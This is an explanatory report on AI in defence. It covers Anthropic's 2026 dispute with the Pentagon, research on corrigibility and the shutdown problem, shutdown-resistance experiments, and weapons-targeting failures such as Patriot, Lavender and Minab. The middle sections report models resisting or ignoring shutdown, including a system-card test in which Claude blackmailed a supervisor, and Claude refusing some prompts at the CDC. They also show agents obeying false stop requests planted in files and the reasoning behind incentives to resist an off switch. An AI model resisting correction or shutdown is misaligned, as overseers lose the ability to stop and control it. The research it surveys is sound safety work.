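A contract can restrict a customer's use of a system without changing the system. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the recorder could not block anything.

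In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also believed that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

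Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

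The government's case was partly technical. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the company had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans.

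The evidence contradicted the claim about remote access. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

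On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mainly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it due process and had no legal basis for the designation under the law at issue in the case. She accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

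A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, this designation stands, but Lin has struck down the other and blocked the wider bans.

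The evidence about remote access does not fully answer the appeals court's concern, because a model can refuse a request as a result of its training, without anyone at Anthropic intervening. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, where a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. The Pentagon can test for such refusals before it deploys a model. But even if a model refused none of 3,000 test prompts, its refusal rate on similar prompts could still be up to 0.1 per cent, and the result would not apply to other kinds of prompts.

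A supplier has much more power over a model it hosts than over one its customer runs. In June 2026, the US government prohibited foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable model. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it cut off access for everyone, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026). An armed force that relied on a hosted model could lose it just as suddenly. Running its own copy would remove that risk but also prevent the supplier from stopping misuse.

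Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the case, objects to the contractual limits themselves, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic had no technical veto, since the Pentagon could have broken both limits without the company finding out. A supplier with such a contract might still sue over a breach it discovered or decline to provide the next model, so the limits could have some influence on a customer that wanted to keep the product.

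Enforcing these limits would require expressing them as something a machine can measure. For autonomous warfare, the weapon could stay locked until a named officer signs an approval for each target, using a key the model cannot access. For surveillance, a gateway could count how many Americans' records the model opens each day and block access beyond a fixed number unless a judge has approved more. An independent inspector with security clearance could check both controls without giving the supplier access to military secrets. An agency could stay below the daily limit by dividing a large search among several tools, so the gateway would have to count across all of them.

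## Will an AI agent that pursues goals accept correction?

Engineers usually design timers, gateways and abort links for machines that will not work against these controls. A missile's guidance computer, for example, calculates how to steer towards a target, and the abort link plays no part in that calculation. But an agent that pursues a goal compares possible actions and picks the one it expects to advance the goal most, and some of those actions may affect its own off switch.

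Suppose an agent in the invented welfare office earns one point for each of 100 claims it closes, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a supervisor will halt it before it starts. If it leaves the supervisor alone, it can expect 80 points. If it spends the time it needs for five claims on preventing the halt, it can expect 95. An agent that only maximises its points will prevent the halt, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote a shorter version of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

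The agent in the coffee argument has only one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that real agents may have several, including respect for what people ask of them, which can outweigh the benefit of staying on. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something revolting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. The coffee argument therefore shows that an agent can have a reason to resist, but whether that reason prevails depends on how much weight the agent's training gave to instructions.

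### Conditions for a corrigible agent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the damage;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even if it creates new agents or modifies itself.

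Part of the attraction, as Nayebi (2026) notes, is that nobody has to specify all of human value first.

Soares and colleagues then tried to write a utility function, the score that an agent maximises, for the simplest kind of correction. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the press, ensure that any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise do its job. It receives its normal score, U_N, unless someone presses the button, in which case it receives U_S, which rewards shutting down.

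The size of that reward matters. If the welfare agent expects 80 points from working and would get 10 for shutting down, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If it would get 200, it gains by making them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, removes both incentives by adding a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action, a:

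f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

E is the average score the agent expects. The agent now expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any score to change the chance of a press. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.

Unfortunately, the agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button, because the correction gives every action the value it would have if the button were never pressed. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. Making the machines stop when the button is pressed takes a little extra work, and Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not do that work, however little it is.

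The correction can also give the agent a reason to press the button after bad luck. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 to the agent. Building an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails is worth 10, because the button then stays unpressed only after heads. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit to doing damage after bad luck so that people press the button. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might solve the coin problem, but they considered the machinery problem harder because it follows from the balancing itself.

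### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their agent maximises a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off. A person who chooses well stops only harmful actions, so an agent that is trying to help gains from letting the person decide.

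Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The agent compares:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- deferring to a faultless person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

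This exceeds 2 only when e is below 0.4. If the person is wrong more often than that, the agent does better by acting alone.

The limit falls as the agent becomes more confident:

| Agent's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Agent acts alone if the person's error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
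| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When gains and losses are equal, an agent that leans towards acting defers only to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. By this reasoning, a welfare model that was right 97 per cent of the time would ignore any reviewer who was wrong more than 3 per cent of the time.

That can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. But the agent relies on its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, so an overconfident agent may reject correction it needs. If it puts the chance that its action is good at 99 per cent when the true figure is 60, it will ignore a person who errs 5 per cent of the time and score an average of 2, when deferring would have scored 5.5.

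Later analyses support the point about confidence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that an agent has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain what the person wants and knows the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that don't account for uncertainty.

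### Why uncertainty may not be enough

Uncertainty helps only if it covers the mistake the programmers made. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which one agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so that it counts a serious harm as a benefit. Such an agent is still unsure what the person prefers, but carrying on looks better than stopping under every preference it considers possible, so it ignores the shutdown instruction. This loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, and since no game can gain more than 2, the average result is a loss.

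Carey found that the person could gain 0.9 on average if separate code forced the agent to shut down when told to. This is a good argument for a hard-wired stop, which needs only one small component to be correct. But if the faulty agent could reach its goal by a route on which the button did not work, it would take that route, and the person would again lose.

Even without a programming error, the benefit of asking can be tiny. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a booking assistant that is 90 per cent sure its user would like an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. On these figures, if the assistant misheard 1.3 per cent of her answers, it would do better not to ask. Neth adds that an agent that gives extra weight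 to the worst case may rationally avoid information, because information can mislead.

An agent may also know things that the person doesn't. In a game devised by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, while the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. The payoffs are:

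| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should allow the code only on a computer with the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, which can crash an old computer. So an agent with exactly the right goal may still act without asking a perfectly rational user. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

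In this game the user is better off when the agent bypasses them, so making an agent helpful doesn't guarantee that it will be corrigible. A government that wants a person to decide has to require human control even when the agent would do better alone.

### Later proposals

An agent that learns from experience can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. Outdoor work therefore earns only 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns to stay inside.

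The remedy depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard methods for estimating how much future reward each action will bring. Sarsa updates its estimate using the next action the robot takes, so an action an operator forces on it affects what it learns. Q-learning uses the best next action available, whether or not the robot takes it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually behaves as if no interruption will happen again, and that a small change gives Sarsa the same property.

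Their proof assumes that the robot can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action. Constant interruptions could stop the robot from exploring, so the proof also requires the button to fail sometimes early in training, which might be acceptable in a simulator but hardly in an armed drone.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what they call shutdown instructability, which covers the person as well as the agent. It has three parts:

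- obedience: the agent, and any agents it has created, shut down when the person asks;
- vigilance: the agent ensures that the person asks whenever letting it continue would be worse than stopping it;
- caution: stopping the agent never leaves the person worse off than an agreed neutral level.

The caution requirement stops an agent from making itself indispensable. Without it, a payments agent might reorganise a welfare office so thoroughly that nobody else could pay the claimants. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties will not harm the person on average. But such an agent could still manipulate people if it did enough good at the same time, for instance by curing cancer while persuading them to give it more computing power. Vigilance is also hard for a reviewer who sees 300 files a day.

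Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Thornley proposes to solve this by dropping the usual assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. The agent would have preferences between futures of the same length, but none between a shorter future and a longer one. If an agent processing claims were due to be shut down at five o'clock, it would still try to close as many as possible before then, but it would have no reason to delay the shutdown until six.

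Thorstad describes small agents that Cullen and colleagues trained this way. The agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that delays the end of the game. The reward encourages them to choose short and long games equally often, and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they choose. The agents came close to the best possible score on both. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, an ideally neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary one collects 100. This loss arises only where an agent can influence when it stops, which is where an operator might most want to accept it. These agents are also much simpler than one that works through case files, so the results may not carry over.

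More recent schemes are meant to provide guarantees. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. The method satisfies all of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button except the one about creating other agents, which needs an extension. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving the AI the goal of being shut down and placing the button between an inner sandbox and a stronger outer barrier. An AI that became able to escape the sandbox would press the button before it could break the outer barrier.

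The proof sketched for this scheme needs strong assumptions: the designers foresee every dangerous ability, the AI's abilities don't jump suddenly, the AI really pursues shutdown, and people don't simply restart it and continue. Soares and colleagues had also objected that an AI that seeks shutdown might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, consider that problem less serious than it looks.

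### What agents do when told to stop

The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

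An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent of runs for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the instruction added that shutdown came before the current task, and in 2 per cent when it said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind think ambiguous instructions explain these results. The models were told both to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down. When the team specified which instruction took priority and how to comply, all three models they tested stopped resisting. The models still complied when told that a more capable system would replace them. They also complied every time if the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive.

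This account of the maths experiment is convincing, but it gives operators only limited reassurance. The welfare agent prevented its halt because it was trying to finish its work, and it did not value survival either. Someone who needs to stop an agent quickly may not have time to find out which instruction it has put first.

Laboratories also publish shutdown tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Thorstad cites a test from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. The scenario was contrived, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

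In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested models on more ordinary work. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents and developers working on software, then observed how a model responded. Seven models each faced 150 recordings, with six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check whether a request carried a trusted operator's digital signature. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on real developers' sessions.

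The researchers also ran smaller tests without signatures or any mention of a trusted operator. In some of these they hid a false stop request in a file or query result, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
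| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check that requests were genuine, the models that stopped most reliably for real requests were also the easiest to stop with false ones. An abort signal without a secret code has the same weakness. A signature check reduced failures to stop for six of the seven models, in most cases by a large factor.

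Signing the requests did not eliminate the failures. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". When told to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its budget, it decided to hurry. In 77 per cent of the failures in runs without signatures, the model carried on working without refusing or asking for a delay. A monitor that looked only for refusals would miss most of these failures.

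Biyani and colleagues measured whether models stopped when asked, not whether they would sabotage an off switch. An operator who controls the computer can still shut down an agent that ignores a request to stop. The figures matter most when the operator needs the agent to cooperate, for example by leaving a half-finished database in a safe state.

### Training agents to accept correction

Developers can also directly train a model to accept correction. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave. The January 2026 version gives high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current stage of its development. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist correction through deception, sabotage or escape. Anthropic uses the document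 to produce example conversations and rank possible answers, and trains Claude to make the preferred answers more likely.

The distinction between refusing and resisting matters to a military buyer. A model that declines to draft a target list but lets its operator shut it down or replace it is corrigible in this sense, even though it refused an order.

Soares and colleagues doubted that penalties for bad behaviour would be enough, because an agent that still had a reason to deceive its programmers would look for methods the penalties did not cover. They thought it unwise to build a system that runs such a search at all. The researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. He thinks training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown may produce an agent that is roughly corrigible and helps people correct its remaining faults. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage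 to an agent whatever its goal. It calls Christiano's kind of corrigibility the strongest reply to its own argument and concludes that no existing result settles the matter.

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, almost always stopped when it could check a signature, but often kept working when it could not. It obeyed only one of the 32 false requests. This behavior is consistent with training that taught the model to accept correction from the right people, but also with training that mainly taught it to distrust instructions from unknown sources. Neither explanation is enough to predict what a much more capable model would do if it had a strong reason to keep working.

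### Weapons and office software

Most of the weapons and government software described so far do not raise this problem. A face matcher, a fraud score and a loitering munition with a fixed classifier do not make plans that take into account being switched off. Their operators should worry instead about jammed communication links and false matches.

Two of the theoretical results also apply to simpler systems. One is the arithmetic of the off-switch game, which covers any software that decides when to consult a person. If a munition requests approval only when its classifier's score is below 95 per cent, it will not request approval for a bus that the classifier labels a tank with a score of 95 per cent or more. The designer can avoid this by requiring approval at every score.

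The warehouse robot's problem could affect any machine that keeps learning in use. Suppose a patrol drone earns a reward for each vehicle it finds, and its operators often recall it when it is in radio range. The drone might learn to search where the signal is weak. Freezing its weights before launch prevents this. That is a practical reason for the Geneva draft's measure against weapons that change their mission parameters through machine learning.

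Agents built on language models are different because they plan, use tools and may start other programs. The stop-request tests apply most directly to these agents, although the test tasks involved software development rather than benefits or intelligence work. An agency that adopts such an agent should sign its stop requests, state in the agent's instructions that these requests take priority over every task, and keep a way to shut down the agent and any programs it has started from outside the agent itself.

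The agency can then write a test into the contract. It could insert 3,000 signed requests to stop at random points in recordings of its own casework and hide another 3,000 false ones in claimants' letters. A perfect score would put each failure rate on such material below about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The false requests need their own pass mark, because an agent that stopped whenever it saw the word "stop" would obey every signed request but would also let any claimant halt the office's work with a letter.

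## What has happened in weapons and military targeting?

The best-known failures in weapons and military targeting have had simple causes, such as wrong classifications, outdated data and people who had only seconds to decide. Investigators have publicly explained only some of these failures.

### Two allied aircraft over Iraq

Patriot is an American air defence system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and none did any damage. But the crews also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

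The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time as less than ten seconds.

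The computer had classified the Tornado by its flight profile and its failure to reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been limited to the missiles Iraq was known to have. It found several other causes:

- The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.
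- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

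Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that commanders then left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that they could take a second look before each shot. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. The official finding was slightly different. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

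An army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist who led the army's later study of the shootdowns, thought this unfair because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. The standby setting did prevent firing, but lifting it also released the weapon to fire. A separate command to fire would have given the director the pause he wanted.

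Patriot's record also shows how an accuracy figure can mislead. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 of them. A supplier could have met a contract requirement to spare 99.99 per cent of friendly flights, yet two of the 11 targets American crews fired on were friendly. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate meant that a large share of engagements were against friendly aircraft.

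Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this, according to Hawley. The general who asked for the study described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios and better classification software among the later improvements. The army also increased oversight of firing decisions and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. The British inquiry led to recommendations for a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each transponder after take-off.

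These changes did not solve the problem. Hawley wrote that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. In 2017 he reported that they still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Lavender and the target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Common Dreams, their reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to find targets. The officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the army has been able to check their account against its records.

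According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to examine why Lavender had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the person was male. The army allegedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, a figure that, according to +972, came from a manual check of several hundred names.

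Lavender identified as many as 37,000 potential targets, according to the Guardian report that Nover cites in *Israel’s lethal AI*. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, reviewing every name would have taken about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. Checking that the target was male would catch a mistake only if the person was a woman or girl, so almost any man Lavender wrongly marked would pass.

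The error rate also leaves out most of the civilian harm. A strike that killed a correctly identified militant and his children would not count as an error by Lavender. According to The Conversation, the army allegedly used another tool, Where's Daddy?, to learn when marked men returned home, often to their families. Officers told +972 that in the early weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. A third tool, Habsora, or the Gospel, marked buildings rather than people.

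The army confirmed that its intelligence officers used AI, but said the output was only advisory and people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement to the Guardian, the army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

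The army's use of AI and the existence of a system of this kind are well established. The error rate, the 20-second reviews and the permitted civilian deaths remain allegations, although they come from several insiders. The most important question is whether officers examined the targets independently. The army's reply doesn't settle this, because even a person who approves a name in 20 seconds has formally made the decision. Records of review times, override rates and the files officers opened would show whether they did.

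### Drones that lose their link in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually carry a camera, and a pilot steers them by watching the video. Near the target, jamming often breaks the radio link. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot:

1. The pilot marks a target on the video while the link still works.
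2. Software stores the target's appearance and looks for the best match in each new frame.
3. The drone steers to keep that match in the centre of the image until it hits.

A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person has selected the target. But if it covers the last 500 metres at 25 m/s, nobody can call it off for 20 seconds. In that time a civilian car might pull up beside the target, or the software might start following a similar-looking vehicle.

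Autonomous guidance may bring a large military benefit. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that it could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Each hit would then take one or two drones instead of five to ten. These figures are an estimate from the field rather than the result of a controlled trial, and they do not show whether the pilot chose a lawful target.

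Engineers have two ways to reduce the loss of control. They can program the drone to abort when the match becomes poor, which needs no radio link but depends on the software detecting its own mistake. They can also replace the radio with a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone. Jamming does not affect the fibre, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact, but the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Both sides in the war use fibre-optic drones in large numbers.

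Developers have also given drones software that recognises vehicles and soldiers without a pilot marking them. A drone that is allowed to choose one of these targets and attack it after losing its link to the pilot is an autonomous weapon. There are no reliable public figures on how often units allow this or how often the software picks the wrong target.

Some people in the industry worry even about systems that keep a person involved. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer argued that an American strike on an Iranian school had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

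### Maven and the school in Minab

A strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people there, 123 of them children. The mission rejected the possibility that the attackers had hit the school by accident while aiming at a neighbouring military facility (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*), and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

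The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

Claims about AI's role come mainly from a Bloomberg investigation, which relied on people involved in that inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it:

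- Military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.
- The Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets, included it among the sites it recommended for the first day.
- Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.
- Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, partly because of staff cuts.

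Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

The UN's conclusion that the attackers aimed at the school is compatible with Bloomberg's account. Planners may have mistaken the building for something else, and the missiles may have hit it as intended. In that case, a reviewer would have needed the source and date of the record behind the recommendation. A reviewer who saw that the record was years old could have asked for a recent image. Better missile guidance or a more faithful explanation of Maven's model would not have helped.

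The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN's reporting in The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them by late October. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

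Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks could help if they compare old records with new images, but they will probably repeat the same mistakes if they rely on the same records as Maven.

Maven has been in use for much longer. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven's image recognition correctly detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, but this did not establish who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle, which killed two men and cost a third his arm. The survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second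 review.

Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that the system had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but Maven may not have been the cause, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without them.

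### What armed forces gain from autonomy

The military case for autonomy is strongest when people are too slow. If ten ballistic missiles arrive within a minute, one operator has six seconds for each. Although Hawley criticizes Patriot, he thinks such attacks clearly require a high level of automation. After the second shootdown, batteries had to wait for the Air Force's permission, even though a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for it. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles arrived.

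Lost communications are another good reason for autonomy. An army whose drones fail when jammed has to send more of them or use artillery, which may be less precise. Autonomous terminal guidance can therefore save drones and spare civilians near a target.

The claim that AI makes targeting itself more precise is less well supported. Software that finds targets faster can give officers more time to check each one, or let them attack more targets in the same time. Available accounts of Minab and Gaza suggest that armed forces mostly used it to attack more targets. Commanders chose that use, which the software did not require, and a limit on how many targets each officer may approve per hour would change it.

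### How armed forces test and review these systems

American weapons normally go through developmental testing, in which engineers check whether they meet the specification, and then operational testing, in which ordinary troops use them in realistic conditions. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees operational testing for major programmes and reports its findings to Congress.

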